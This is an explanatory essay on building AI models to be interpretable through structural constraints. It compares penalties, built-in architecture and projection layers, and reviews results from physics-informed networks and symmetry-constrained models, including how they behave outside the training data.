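# Building AI models to be interpretable through constraints on their internal structure

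## Background: reading a model's internals and constraining them

Interpretability is the study of how a machine-learning model arrives at its outputs. Most of this work is post hoc. A developer trains a model to perform well, without considering whether people can follow what it does, and researchers then try to explain it. A smaller body of work restricts the model's architecture or training so that people can read some of its internals, and the resulting models are interpretable by construction. The idea is old in statistics, and scientists who use neural networks to simulate physical systems rely on a version of it. In AI safety, the approach is attractive because it could help with oversight. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has an ability but cannot establish that it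 lacks one. An overseer who could read the model's computation would have evidence beyond those tests.

### What there is to read

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic on lists of numbers. At each step, the network multiplies the incoming numbers by coefficients called weights, adds up the products, and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each position in the resulting list is a neuron, and its value, which depends on the input, is its activation. The weights stay the same after training ends.

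Training sets a model's weights. Developers choose a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are on a batch of examples, and an optimisation procedure repeatedly shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. For a language model, the basic loss measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. It depends only on the outputs, so two networks with identical outputs get the same loss even if one has a much clearer internal structure.

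Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer reads the stream and adds to it. The attention part of a layer moves information between tokens, so that a pronoun can pick up information from the name it refers to. The other part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), transforms each token's numbers separately. Because layers only add, the stream at any depth equals the starting numbers plus everything earlier layers added, which lets researchers split the computation into contributions from single components. But all components write to the same stream, in whatever format lowers the training loss.

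### Why single neurons are hard to read

A network would be fairly easy to interpret if each neuron represented only one thing. Some do, particularly in image models, where researchers have found neurons that respond to curves. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes neurons that represent only one thing as rare in large language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context.

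The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons, so that one neuron takes part in many. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this is a city name". *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates superposition with colours. Suppose a network has only two neurons and must record amounts of red, green and blue. It can assign each colour a direction in the plane, with the three directions 120 degrees apart. Red then lies along the first neuron's axis, while green and blue each register on both neurons. Some mixtures land on the same point, such as a dark red and a medium salmon, which contains all three colours. If no colour contains more than two of the three ingredients, which rules out salmon and white, the two neurons' values identify the colour,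 even though neither neuron represents a single colour.

Elhage and colleagues saw this arrangement emerge in small networks trained to compress five synthetic features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon. Rare features seldom occur together, so sharing space seldom causes an error, and the network can represent more of them. Ivanitskiy and colleagues report that if the directions are spread as evenly as possible, a simple readout can always identify the active features as long as their number stays below roughly the square root of the number of neurons, which is on the order of a hundred for a layer of 10,000.

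On this account, successful training produces unreadable neurons. It is less certain how far the account holds for real language models. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and cite work in which neurons came to respond to several unrelated things even though the network had enough neurons to represent them separately. If a shortage of neurons is the cause, designing models with more neurons or stronger pressure toward sparse activity should help, but extra neurons alone will not undo the mixing if it also has other causes.

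### Explaining a model afterwards, or building one to be read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example of a misleading post hoc explanation. A model uses age and criminal history, but not race, to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Because both inputs correlate with race in the data, an analyst who fits a second, simpler model to copy the first one's predictions could get a rule that uses race. The copy might match nearly all of the original's predictions and still lack faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what the model computes.

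Rudin contrasts this with a model made of three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. An algorithm called CORELS found these rules in data from Broward County, Florida, where they did about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use and that has more than 130 inputs. The rules are both the model and its explanation, so someone who objects to the use of sex in the first rule can see it and argue about it.

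The race example counts against one kind of post hoc method, the imitation model. Other methods change an activation inside the network and observe the effect on the output, which gives them a better claim to faithfulness. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) accept this in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, but object that the findings are too fine-grained to assemble easily into an account of the whole model. The case for building interpretability into language models therefore rests mostly on post hoc explanations being incomplete rather than false.

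Rudin's 2019 paper is the best-known statement of that case. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful features. Rudin reports that in a project on electrical failures in New York, competing algorithms differed by at most 1%, while the ability to interpret the results and reprocess the data led to significant improvements. The argument is easier to make for records of age and prior offences, because every column already means something, which isn't true of pixels or tokens. Rudin concedes that interpretability is much harder to define in computer vision.

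In 2020 the alignment researcher Daniel Filan extended this hope to large neural networks. Filan wanted developers to be able to check, before deployment, whether a system could or would cause a catastrophe. Ideally, they would regularise the system for transparency during training, which means adding pressure toward readable internals, with little or no loss of performance. Part of the reasoning was that many different settings of a network's weights perform about equally well, so some of them may be readable. This is suggestive at best, because all of those settings could still be unreadable.

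Gao and colleagues trace a line from the additive models of 1980s statistics, which sum one curve per input variable, to language models that predict through named concepts and others trained with most of their weights at zero. Over that time, designers have tended to move from structures they specify in full to looser ones that training fills in. In practice, someone still has to interpret a language model that is built to be interpretable. Barez and colleagues treat interpretability as a matter of degree and say only that current methods make a model easier to analyse, with less lost between the analysis and the original computation.

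### Hard and soft constraints

A structural constraint is a requirement on a model's weights, activations or layout that designers impose during training. For example, they might want no more than ten neurons in a layer to be active at once. A hard constraint builds this limit into the computation by keeping the layer's ten largest activations and setting the rest to zero, so it holds on every input. A soft constraint, or penalty, adds a term to the training loss that increases with each active neuron beyond ten. The network can still exceed ten where doing so reduces its prediction loss by more than the added penalty.

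The difference is clearest off-distribution, on inputs unlike those seen in training, because a penalty acts only on the training examples. *Learning with Embedded Linear Equality Constraints via Variational Bayesian Inference* (2026) points out that physics-informed neural networks, which are trained with a penalty for breaking physical equations, are not guaranteed to satisfy those equations everywhere, either during training or in use. This is a serious gap for an overseer, who most needs a guarantee in unusual situations.

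However, a hard constraint guarantees only the property it enforces. If ten neurons are active on every input, each of them may still respond to several unrelated things, such as cities, dates and program code.

### What an overseer needs from an imposed structure

The first requirement, *use*, is that the model must compute with the structure. Gao and colleagues apply this test to decide whether a method is intrinsic, their word for interpretable by construction. The readable components must lie on the path from input to output, so that changing them changes the output.

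In *LAWFUL*, Chen, Parker and Arora (2026) studied a network that turns motion-capture recordings of a walking person into the radar signal the person would produce. Physics partly determines the correct signal, because the Doppler frequency is proportional to the person's speed toward or away from the radar. Neither quantity appeared in the training data. To test whether the network used this speed, they scaled it up and down and measured whether the output shifted in proportion. They then let the change reach only selected parts of the network and found a circuit, a small part of a network that carries out one behaviour, that used half of the 18 components and recovered 91% of the agreement with the Doppler relationship. Finding the speed in the activations would have been easier but would not have shown that the network uses it.

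The structure must also represent what its label describes. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, distinguish understanding a model's structure from connecting that structure to knowledge of the subject, and consider it fairly common to have the former without the latter. *A Taxonomy of Training-Time Interpretability*, a blog essay, describes a neuron that fires on exactly one arbitrary type of token. The neuron passes a test for having a single meaning, but the reader learns nothing from it. Named variables carry a subtler danger. In a lending model, a variable labelled "income" might also carry traces of the applicant's postcode, and the model might use them. Such extra information, beyond what the label describes, is called leakage, and it violates the requirement of *meaning*.

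Finally, *coverage* is the share of the model's computation that the readable structure accounts for. Designers often leave an unconstrained path, called a residual channel, because performance suffers without one. (It is unrelated to the transformer's residual stream.) For example, *A Naive Proposal for Constructing Interpretable AI*, a speculative forum post, proposes having a language model label a network's neurons, training each neuron to match its label, and then adding some unlabelled neurons to recover lost performance. According to the post, the unlabelled neurons would probably be messy, but the mess would stay in one place. An overseer would worry about those neurons because they could carry out a harmful computation while every labelled neuron still matched its label. How much coverage is enough depends on the purpose. A partial view can be enough to debug a known fault, but ruling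 out a hidden behaviour requires nearly full coverage.

### Why look to science, and where the comparison is weak

It is hard to tell whether a language model meets any of these requirements, because nobody knows what the right internals look like. Researchers in scientific machine learning, who train networks to model physical or other natural systems, often do know. They may have the governing law as an equation, in which case they can measure violations of it.

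Bukowski, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Is Not Physics*, trained a generative model on the motion of projectiles, pendulums and springs. Its predicted paths stayed close to the true ones. The energy along each path should have been constant, but it varied between 7,500 and 36,000 times as much as in the reference data. These multiples exaggerate the problem because energy in the reference data varies only through numerical error. For the pendulum, the drift had a standard deviation of about 0.02, in units where the gravitational term alone can reach 9.81. The drift still violates conservation of energy, and the prediction error did not reveal it. The model of planetary orbits in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) is a starker case. It predicted trajectories very well, but when researchers trained it further on a few examples to output the force at each point, its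 outputs implied a nonsensical force law. The researchers could tell that the law was wrong because Newton's law is already known.

In science, researchers can also test models far outside their training range. Wang, Priye and colleagues (2026), in *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models*, built small simulators of electromagnetic and fluid systems and removed one piece of imposed structure at a time to see which behaviour disappeared. They ran the models for 50,000 steps, at least a hundred times the length of a training run. They explain that such tests are necessary because no amount of data from inside the training range can determine how a model should respond outside it, unless something restricts how a quantity such as gravity enters the equations.

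But Wang and colleagues had to give their models the general form of the dynamics, the place where energy can leave the system, and the way each adjustable quantity enters the dynamics. Nobody can specify the equivalent for a language model, because nobody has an equation for good reasoning. Designers rely instead on generic properties such as sparsity, or on lists of human concepts that may be incomplete or wrong. These simulators are also much smaller, with around nine thousand parameters, while large language models have billions.

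A constraint's failure in a scientific model is therefore better evidence about language models than its success. If a constraint fails in a tiny model of a fluid whose law is known, there is little reason to expect it to do better in a language model, where no such law is known. A constraint that works in the fluid model may do so only because its designers had the right law to impose.

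## How a constraint is enforced: penalties, built-in structure and projection

Suppose a network has two outputs, *a* and *b*, that must sum to 1 because they are the shares of two ingredients in a mixture. For one input, the measured shares are 0.7 and 0.5. These sum to 1.2, so at least one measurement is wrong, and a network that matches both breaks the rule by 0.2. Designers can penalize violations during training, build the rule into the architecture, or correct the outputs after the network produces them.

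### Adding a penalty to the loss

A penalty leaves the network as it is and changes what training minimises. With squared error, the loss becomes

(a − 0.7)² + (b − 0.5)² + λ(a + b − 1)²

The designer chooses λ (lambda), which sets how much a violation costs relative to an error on the data. At the minimum, the slope with respect to each output is zero, which gives a = 0.7 − λv and b = 0.5 − λv, where v = a + b − 1 is the remaining violation. Adding the two equations gives v = 0.2 − 2λv, so

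v = 0.2 / (1 + 2λ)

The violation shrinks as the penalty weight λ grows but never reaches zero. If the outputs summed to exactly 1, moving them slightly back toward the measurements would reduce the error by more than it increased the penalty.

| λ | Outputs | Remaining violation | Squared error on the data | Steepest ÷ flattest curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 and 0.500 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
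| 1 | 0.633 and 0.433 | 0.067 | 0.0089 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.605 and 0.405 | 0.0095 | 0.0181 | 21 |
| 100 | 0.6005 and 0.4005 | 0.001 | 0.0198 | 201 |

The last column shows why designers can't just pick a very large λ. If both outputs rise by the same amount, their sum changes and the loss has curvature 2 + 4λ. If one rises and the other falls by the same amount, the sum and the penalty don't change, so the curvature is only 2. The ratio of the two curvatures is 1 + 2λ.

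Training moves downhill in steps proportional to the slope. The steps must be small enough not to overshoot in the steep direction, which makes them very small in the flat one. If the step size is set to land exactly on the minimum in the steep direction, each step removes only 1/(1 + 2λ) of the remaining error in the flat direction. Halving that error takes 2 steps at λ = 1, 15 at λ = 10 and 139 at λ = 100. The flat direction here is the difference between the two shares, which depends only on the data, so a strong penalty slows the learning of a quantity it does not constrain. Real training adjusts weights rather than outputs, and standard optimisers partly compensate for uneven curvature, so the formula illustrates the problem but does not predict its size in a large network.

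The augmented Lagrangian method avoids the need for a very large λ by adding a second term, μ(a + b − 1), where μ is an adjustable coefficient called a Lagrange multiplier. Training runs until it converges, an outer loop raises μ by 2λv, and training resumes. In the example, each round divides the violation by 1 + 2λ. With λ = 1, the violation falls from 0.067 to 0.022 to 0.007 while the curvature ratio stays at 3, and the outputs approach 0.6 and 0.4.

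This method has been awkward in practice. Chen, Constante Flores and Li (2024), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Linear Equality Constraints*, point out that every round needs enough training to bring the violation close to zero, which takes computing time, and that bad starting values can leave training stuck at a poor solution. According to *Constrained deep networks* (2019), researchers had largely avoided Lagrangian methods for deep networks, possibly for these reasons, and commonly used penalties because they are simple. Another weakness, which penalties share, is that the method acts only on the training inputs.

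### Building the constraint into the architecture

A designer can instead have the network predict only some of the quantities and use a fixed formula to calculate the rest. Here the network would output only *a*, and a final step would set b = 1 − a, so the outputs would obey the rule whatever the weights were. Training on both measurements minimises (a − 0.7)² + (1 − a − 0.5)², which gives a = 0.6 and b = 0.4. Training on the first measurement alone would give a = 0.7 and b = 0.3. The choice of loss therefore still determines how the sum is divided between the outputs.

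Min and Azizan (2024) note in *HardNet* that some ordinary network components already have constraints built into their structure. A softmax, which language models use as their last step, exponentiates each number in a list and divides by the total, so the results are positive and sum to 1 on every input. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position in an image, so shifting the input shifts the output correspondingly, a property called shift equivariance.

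Computing the remaining quantities doesn't always work. Min and Azizan give the constraint x·y₁ + (x − 1)·y₂ = 1, where x is the input and y₁ and y₂ are the outputs. At x = 1, y₂ drops out of the equation, and at x = 0, y₁ does. So whichever output the network predicts, the other can't be computed from the constraint at one of these inputs.

### Projecting each output onto the allowed set

With projection, the network produces raw outputs, and an added layer replaces them with the nearest values that satisfy the constraint. For example, if two outputs must sum to exactly 1 and the network produces 0.7 and 0.5, the layer subtracts 0.1 from each and returns 0.6 and 0.4.

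For linear equations there is a formula. Write the raw outputs as a list ŷ and the constraints as By = c, where B is a table of coefficients. The corrected outputs are

ỹ = ŷ − Bᵀ(BBᵀ)⁻¹(Bŷ − c)

The last bracket lists the violations, and the matrices in front of it spread each violation over the outputs so that the total change is as small as possible. In the example, B is the row (1, 1), BBᵀ is 2 and the violation is 0.2, so the layer subtracts 0.1 from each output. Chen and colleagues build this calculation into a network as two layers with fixed weights.

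A single inequality is just as easy to enforce. If the shares may sum to at most 1, the layer makes the same correction when the total is too high and otherwise leaves the shares unchanged. Several inequalities are harder, because correcting one violation can create another, and in general no formula gives the nearest allowed point. The ten-neuron limit described earlier is also a projection, because for activations that are never negative it gives the nearest list with at most ten active neurons.

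A designer can add the projection after training or train with it in place. When the projection is part of training, the loss compares the corrected outputs with the data, and the training signal passes back through the projection to the weights. Min and Azizan report that this performs better than correcting outputs only when the model is in use. But it can leave the raw outputs without a sensible scale, which matters to anyone trying to interpret the network. For example, raw outputs of 0.7 and 0.5 lead to 0.6 and 0.4, but so do raw outputs of 5.7 and 5.5. The loss is the same for both, so training doesn't favor the more sensible pair. The constraint holds only from the projection layer onward.

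### Physics-informed neural networks

Much of the experience with penalties that encode known laws comes from physics-informed neural networks, which are trained to solve a known equation that governs a system. The network takes a position x and a time t and outputs a quantity u, such as a temperature. Software can calculate exactly how u changes with x and t, and therefore how far the output violates the equation at any point. Training samples many points, averages the squared violations, multiplies the average by λ, and adds it to a loss that measures the mismatch with the known starting state and the conditions at the edges. Training needs no examples of the solution itself.

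Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, tried this on equations simple enough to have exact solutions. One was convection,

∂u/∂t + β ∂u/∂x = 0

which carries a pattern along at speed β without changing its shape. Starting from a sine wave, the solution is the same wave in motion, sin(x − βt). They used a four-layer network with 50 neurons per layer, tried a wide range of learning rates, and averaged over at least ten random starts. At low speeds the network did well. At β = 20 its error was 75% of the size of the true solution, at β = 30 it was 90%, and at β = 40 it was 96%. Predicting zero everywhere would score 100%.

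On an equation for a chemical reaction, ∂u/∂t = ρu(1 − u), the error was at least 98% once the reaction rate ρ reached 5, and the network predicted values close to zero everywhere. Zero satisfies the equation, so a network that outputs it is penalized only for missing the starting state. *DAE-HardNet* (Golder, Roy and Hasan, 2025) describes a general version of the problem, in which training can often shrink the violation by flattening the output, because the equation's terms are rates of change.

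Krishnapriyan and colleagues showed that the network was large enough to represent a good solution, but ordinary training had failed to find the weights for it. They kept the architecture and trained first at a low convection speed β, then used the resulting weights as the starting point for a higher speed. This cut the error from 90% to 2% at β = 30 and from 96% to 5% at β = 40. They also split time into short segments and solved them in order, starting each from the end of the last. For a reaction with diffusion, this cut errors of 51–96% to 1–3%. It helped less with convection, where the error at β = 40 was still 24%.

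Tuning λ did not fix the original method. Raising it made the loss more rugged around the trained weights, while lowering it made the loss smoother but produced solutions that violated the equation. The problem resembles the uneven curvature in the two-share example, but on a much larger scale. Rates of change amplify fine ripples in the output, so the penalty is far steeper in some directions than in others. Krishnapriyan and colleagues estimate that for convection this disparity grows as (βN)², where N is the number of grid points. With β = 30 and N = 100, that is on the order of nine million. They say this is one of several factors behind the difficulty.

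Later work has reduced these failures but has not removed their cause. In 2025, Golder and colleagues still listed slow convergence as a drawback of physics-informed networks, and noted that the two remedies lower the error but do not guarantee that the equation holds.

How much of this carries over to readable language models depends on the penalty. Krishnapriyan and colleagues stress that a penalty built from rates of change is very different from the simple penalties on the size of weights common in machine learning. A penalty on the number or size of active neurons is closer to the simple kind, so it may not fail in the same way. More generally, a good constrained network may exist even when training with a penalty gives poor results.

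### A sweep from weak penalties to a hard constraint

*Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (Iftakher, Golder and colleagues, 2025) compares penalties with projection. Most of its constraints are nonlinear, so the formula above does not apply. Its projection layer uses Newton's method, which repeatedly replaces curved constraints with straight-line approximations and solves them. The main experiment allowed 30 rounds of this per prediction. The result satisfies the constraints to within a chosen tolerance, but for some constraint shapes it may not be the nearest allowed point.

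That experiment models a distillation column that separates a refrigerant mixture. A small network predicts nine quantities, such as the flows and compositions of the products, from two flow rates and an operating ratio. Six equations link these quantities, for example by requiring that whatever flows in also flows out. Iftakher and colleagues trained the same network without the equations, with a penalty at each of four strengths, and with projection.

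| Model | Mean squared error on held-out data | Mean violation |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.00000004 | 0.239 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | 0.0024 | 0.205 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 0.034 | 0.109 |
| Penalty, λ = 10 | 0.087 | 0.025 |
| Penalty, λ = 100 | 0.108 | 0.0034 |
| Projection | 0.111 | 0.0000002 |

The projected model's high error of 0.111 seems to come from a disagreement between the equations and the data rather than a failure to learn. The unconstrained network fits the data almost perfectly and still violates the equations by 0.239, which implies that the data violate them too. Any model that obeys the equations must therefore have some error on the data. The mismatch probably comes from the two equations that balance each refrigerant separately, since the simulated data satisfy the other four almost exactly.

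When Iftakher and colleagues imposed only those four, projection gave the lowest error, 0.00015, against 0.00019 with no constraint and at least 0.00031 with a penalty. The penalties also left much of the violation in place. It was 0.0069 with no penalty, 0.0039 at λ = 1 and 0.0064 at λ = 100, where the error was also highest. A penalty strong enough to make training difficult can enforce the constraint less well than a weaker one.

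Another of their tests shows the danger of a wrong hard constraint. The network had to learn y = x² for x between 1 and 2 under the rule that y may not exceed x, which is false for nearly every example. Projection made the network satisfy the rule, but its error rose from 0.03 to 0.99. That is about the lowest error possible under the rule, since answering x every time gives an average error of 1.03. More data cannot correct a wrong hard constraint. This risk is modest when the constraint is a physical law, but serious when it is a list of concepts that a language model is supposed to reason with.

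These experiments are very small, with networks of two 64-neuron layers that ran on a laptop. Some of the comparisons also reflect training speed more than final quality. In one test, the targets range from 13 to 69 for one output and from 1 to 3 for the other. The unconstrained network's mean squared error was still 124 after 1,200 passes through the data, so it had not finished learning a simple curve.

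### The case against hard enforcement

*Imposing Hard Constraints on Deep Networks* (Márquez-Neila, Salzmann and Fua, 2017), presented at a workshop on negative results in computer vision, describes an early attempt at hard constraints that performed worse than penalties. Márquez-Neila and colleagues trained a network to locate 17 body joints in three dimensions from a single image, using about 162,000 images of people walking. The constraints came from anatomy, for example that a person's two arms are equally long. In other fields, constrained optimisation beats penalties because it finds the right weighting automatically and satisfies the constraints to machine precision. Here it gave reasonable results but ran slowly, and penalties gave better results with far less computation.

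Márquez-Neila and colleagues enforced hard constraints by adjusting the weights during training, whereas a projection layer corrects the output itself. At each training step, their method took a sample of images, approximated their constraints by linear equations, and solved for a change in the weights that would satisfy them all. The equations from different images often nearly repeat or slightly contradict one another, which makes the solution unstable, and they blame this for the method's poor results. *Homogeneous Linear Inequality Constraints for Neural Network Activations* (2019) adds that even the sampled constraints may fail once the weights have changed. Nothing in the finished network enforces the constraints on a new image. The poor results are good evidence against solving for constrained weights, but they have little bearing on layers that correct every output.

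One fair objection to those layers is the computation they require. OptNet, an early layer, solves a small optimisation problem for every input, and according to the same 2019 paper, the computation this takes grows with the cube of the number of variables and constraints. Constraining thousands of activations in every layer of a language model this way would be infeasible. Newer layers avoid much of this computation when the constraint is simple. Chen and colleagues describe their fixed layers for linear equations as adding no computation. Min and Azizan found a direct formula for enforcing several linear inequalities at once, even when the limits depend on the input. It requires that there be no more constrained quantities than outputs and that none of these quantities duplicate another. The formula moves each violating quantity exactly to its limit and leaves the others unchanged.

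They also proved that a network with this layer can still approximate any function that obeys the constraints. The proof shows only that such an approximation exists, and training may not find it, as the convection experiments showed.

Projection still takes extra computation when the constraints are nonlinear. Golder and colleagues extended projection to differential equations by treating the rates of change as extra outputs and correcting them too. During training they also penalised the gap between the network's own rates of change and the corrected ones. The raw and corrected outputs grew similar, so for some problems they suggest leaving out the projection when the model is in use. The model is then nearly as fast as an ordinary network, but it is no longer guaranteed to satisfy the constraints.

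Another objection is that projection might correct only the network's last step, while a penalty can shape what the whole network learns. Training through the projection partly answers this, because the correction then affects every weight update. Golder and colleagues trained networks to predict the two roots of a quadratic equation. Every version predicted the roots almost perfectly, but they differed in how the roots responded to small changes in the input. On a scale where 1 is perfect and anything below 0 is worse than guessing the average, the worst of these responses scored −4.1 without constraints, −1.4 with a penalty and 1.0 with projection. However, the example favors projection because the two constraints give the sum and product of the roots, which are enough to determine them. The projection layer could therefore solve the problem almost by itself, so the result is weak evidence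 about what the rest of the network learned, which is the open question for interpretability.

Designers can build some constraints into a model and enforce others with penalties. *Adaptive Hard–Soft Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Robust Boundary-Constrained PDE Solving* (Nguyen, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) builds in the conditions at the edges of a region and penalises violations of the equation inside it. The output has the form u = h + m·v, where h matches the known edge values, m is zero at those edges, and v is the trainable network, so v cannot change the output there. On Poisson's equation, which describes steady states such as a settled temperature, the error fell from 0.0015% to 0.00001% and training time from 315 to 123 seconds. The gains in the other two tests mean much less, because the network was given the exact solution in both. In one, h was already that solution, and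 in the other, which was convection again, the network received it as an input, the sine of x − βt.

Training can also determine how strict a constraint is. *Learning with Embedded Linear Equality Constraints via Variational Bayesian Inference* uses a correction layer with an adjustable tolerance r. The layer is a full projection when r is zero and has almost no effect when r is very large. In the two-share example, if the network's uncertainty about each output has a variance of 1, the remaining violation is 0.2r/(2 + r). Setting r = 1/λ turns this into 0.2/(1 + 2λ), the same as under a penalty. Unlike a penalty, the layer makes its correction on every input.

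On noisy data from a simulated battery, this model was about as accurate as an unconstrained one. The median violation fell more than a hundredfold for a rule about voltages and more than ten-thousandfold for a rule about heat. Designers could in principle also use learned tolerances to detect a wrong constraint, since a rule that conflicts with the data should end up with a loose tolerance. The battery experiment gives only weak support for this. The model learned a tight tolerance for the voltage rule. For the heat rule, the tolerance had an average of −1.99 and a spread of 1.00 on a logarithmic scale, almost the same as the −2 and 1 the designers had assumed before training, so the data provided almost no information about how strictly to apply that rule.

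## What happens to imposed structure outside the training data

On an unfamiliar input, a constraint may stop holding, or it may hold while the answer is still wrong. For example, if a mixture's two shares must sum to 1 and the true shares for a new input are 0.6 and 0.4, a network that returns 0.9 and 0.1 satisfies the constraint but is less accurate than one that violates it by returning 0.8 and 0.5.

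If a network's two outputs should sum to 1, an overseer who sees 0.8 and 0.5 can tell that something is wrong without knowing the right answer. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 pass this check whether or not they are correct. Building the rule into the network prevents violations but also removes a warning sign, because the outputs will sum to 1 even on inputs where they are useless.

### Penalties beyond the training range

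A penalty acts only on the training points, so after training it affects the model only through the weights it helped shape. Whether the constraint holds on a new input depends on how the trained function generalizes beyond those points.

*Understanding and Mitigating Extrapolation Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Fesser, Qiu and D'Amico-Wong, 2023) measures how well networks trained with a penalty for violating a known equation satisfy it outside the training data. A small network was trained on times from 0 to 0.5 and tested on times up to 1. The equation is the same at all times, so a network that had learned it in general should have stayed accurate. On Burgers' equation, which describes a wave that steepens as it travels while viscosity smooths it, the error rose from 0.003 inside the training interval to 0.53 outside it, and the average violation of the equation rose from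 0.008 to 1.20. Once the network fitted the training interval, adding layers, neurons, training points or training time made no difference outside it.

The networks did much better on some equations. For one with diffusion and a reaction, the network's solution at time 1 was almost indistinguishable from the true one, although its error also grew exponentially outside the training interval. Fesser and colleagues explain the contrast by splitting each solution into sine waves of different lengths. In the two diffusion problems they tried, the waves stay in the same proportions because they all shrink by the same factor, whereas in the two problems where the networks failed, the proportions change over time. Networks also extrapolated well on a test equation whose solution contained 20 wavelengths in fixed proportions, so short waves alone don't explain the failures.

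These networks seem to have continued a pattern from the training interval, which worked when the pattern persisted beyond it. This makes a penalty hard to rely on, because users must already know how the solution will behave to judge whether to trust the network's prediction. The evidence covers only four main equations and one type of network.

Pretraining improved extrapolation. Fesser and colleagues first trained a network on Burgers' equation at several viscosities, then froze every layer except the last and trained that layer on a new viscosity. The error beyond the training interval fell by 51% on average, with no training past time 0.5 at any stage. It fell by 82% when pretraining covered the whole period up to time 1, but pretraining had then already included the later times, though at other viscosities. Both pretrained networks fitted the training interval less well than a network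 trained from scratch.

A more direct remedy is to evaluate the penalty on the kinds of inputs the network will be used on. This penalty needs no examples of the solution, so a designer who expects to need predictions for times up to 1 can place training points in that range. But the designer must know in advance which unfamiliar inputs will come up, which is impossible for a language model that anyone can prompt with anything.

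### Learned symmetry and built-in symmetry

Rotational symmetry allows a cleaner test, because rotating an example produces a new input whose correct answer is known. If a robot pushes a block, rotating the whole scene rotates the outcome by the same amount. A network can learn this property, called equivariance, from rotated copies of its training examples (augmentation), or a designer can build it into the network.

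*Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (Wang, 2026) compared the two on small models that predict how an action changes a scene. The tasks included simulated block pushing and three-dimensional point clouds. In the built-in version, each internal channel holds a vector, and the layers combine whole vectors using ordinary numbers as coefficients, as in 2*u* − 3*v*. Rotating *u* and *v* rotates the result, whatever the coefficients. The nonlinear steps have the same property, so training can change the weights without breaking the symmetry.

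It follows that the model's error is the same at every orientation. Let F(x) be the prediction for a scene x, let y be the correct outcome, and let g be a rotation. Rotating the scene turns the prediction into gF(x) and the correct outcome into gy. Rotations preserve lengths, so

‖gF(x) − gy‖ = ‖F(x) − y‖

Wang trained both kinds of model on 512 point-cloud examples from a 90-degree range of orientations. Error is scaled so that predicting no change gives an error of 1.

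| Model | Error at trained orientations | Error at random orientations |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in symmetry | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| No built-in symmetry, no augmentation | 0.22 | 3.15 |

The unconstrained model, which had seven times as many parameters, was twice as accurate as the constrained one at orientations covered by its training data and worse than useless at others. The constrained model's built-in symmetry guarantees the same error at every orientation but does not reduce that error, which was a mediocre 0.43.

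More data from the same range of orientations did not solve the problem. With longer training, the unconstrained model's error at other orientations fell until the training set reached about 2,000 examples, then rose from 0.59 to 0.96 by 8,192 examples.

#### Whether size and data can replace the constraint

Wang also tested whether scale could make up for missing orientations. The augmented networks in this test were trained on only part of the full range of rotations, such as half a circle in two dimensions. The largest network had 313 times as many parameters as the model with built-in symmetry, and the largest training set was 16 times the size of the smallest.

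Wang measured how well each network respected the symmetry by comparing the result of rotating the input before prediction with the result of rotating the output afterwards. In a symmetric model, the two results are the same. They differed by 0.34 of the size of the prediction in the best augmented network, and by about 2 × 10⁻⁷, which is rounding error, in the model with built-in symmetry. In two dimensions, the error at uncovered orientations was 30 times the error at covered ones in the smallest network with the least data, and 49 times in the largest network with the most data. Part of this increase comes from using a ratio, since extra data reduced the error at covered orientations faster.

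When augmentation covered every orientation, the ratio fell to 1.06 in two dimensions and 1.46 in three, so most of the accuracy gap had come from missing coverage. The networks still weren't exactly symmetric, with discrepancies of 0.078 and 0.051. Such a discrepancy can matter when a model takes its own predictions as input. For an unconstrained network in two dimensions, it grew from 0.023 after one step to 0.37 after 16, while in the model with built-in symmetry it stayed at rounding error. Both models' predictions became less accurate over those 16 steps, although the symmetric model's errors stayed equal across orientations.

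These experiments ran on a laptop, and most of the artificial worlds were built from the same kind of symmetric operations as the model with built-in symmetry, which gave it an advantage. On recordings from a real robot arm, that model again had equal error at every orientation, while an unconstrained one did 11 times worse on average at random orientations. Wang produced the unfamiliar orientations by rotating the recordings, so the test does not show how either model handles a robot that is actually working in a different position.

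#### Between hard and soft

A designer can also compromise by adding an unconstrained network to the symmetric one and penalising the size of its contribution. A large penalty weight makes the combined model almost fully symmetric, and a small one leaves it almost unconstrained. Wang tried this in worlds where the symmetry was only approximate because one term, like gravity, always acted in a fixed direction.

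The hard model could not represent that term. With the strongest violation of symmetry in two dimensions, the loosest combined model fitted the covered orientations 225 times better than the hard model did. But it did 34 to 45 times worse at new orientations than at covered ones, while the hard model did equally well at both. In a world with perfect symmetry, the loosest model's discrepancy was still about 100,000 times the rounding error. Loosening the constraint immediately lost exactness, whether or not the task required the extra freedom.

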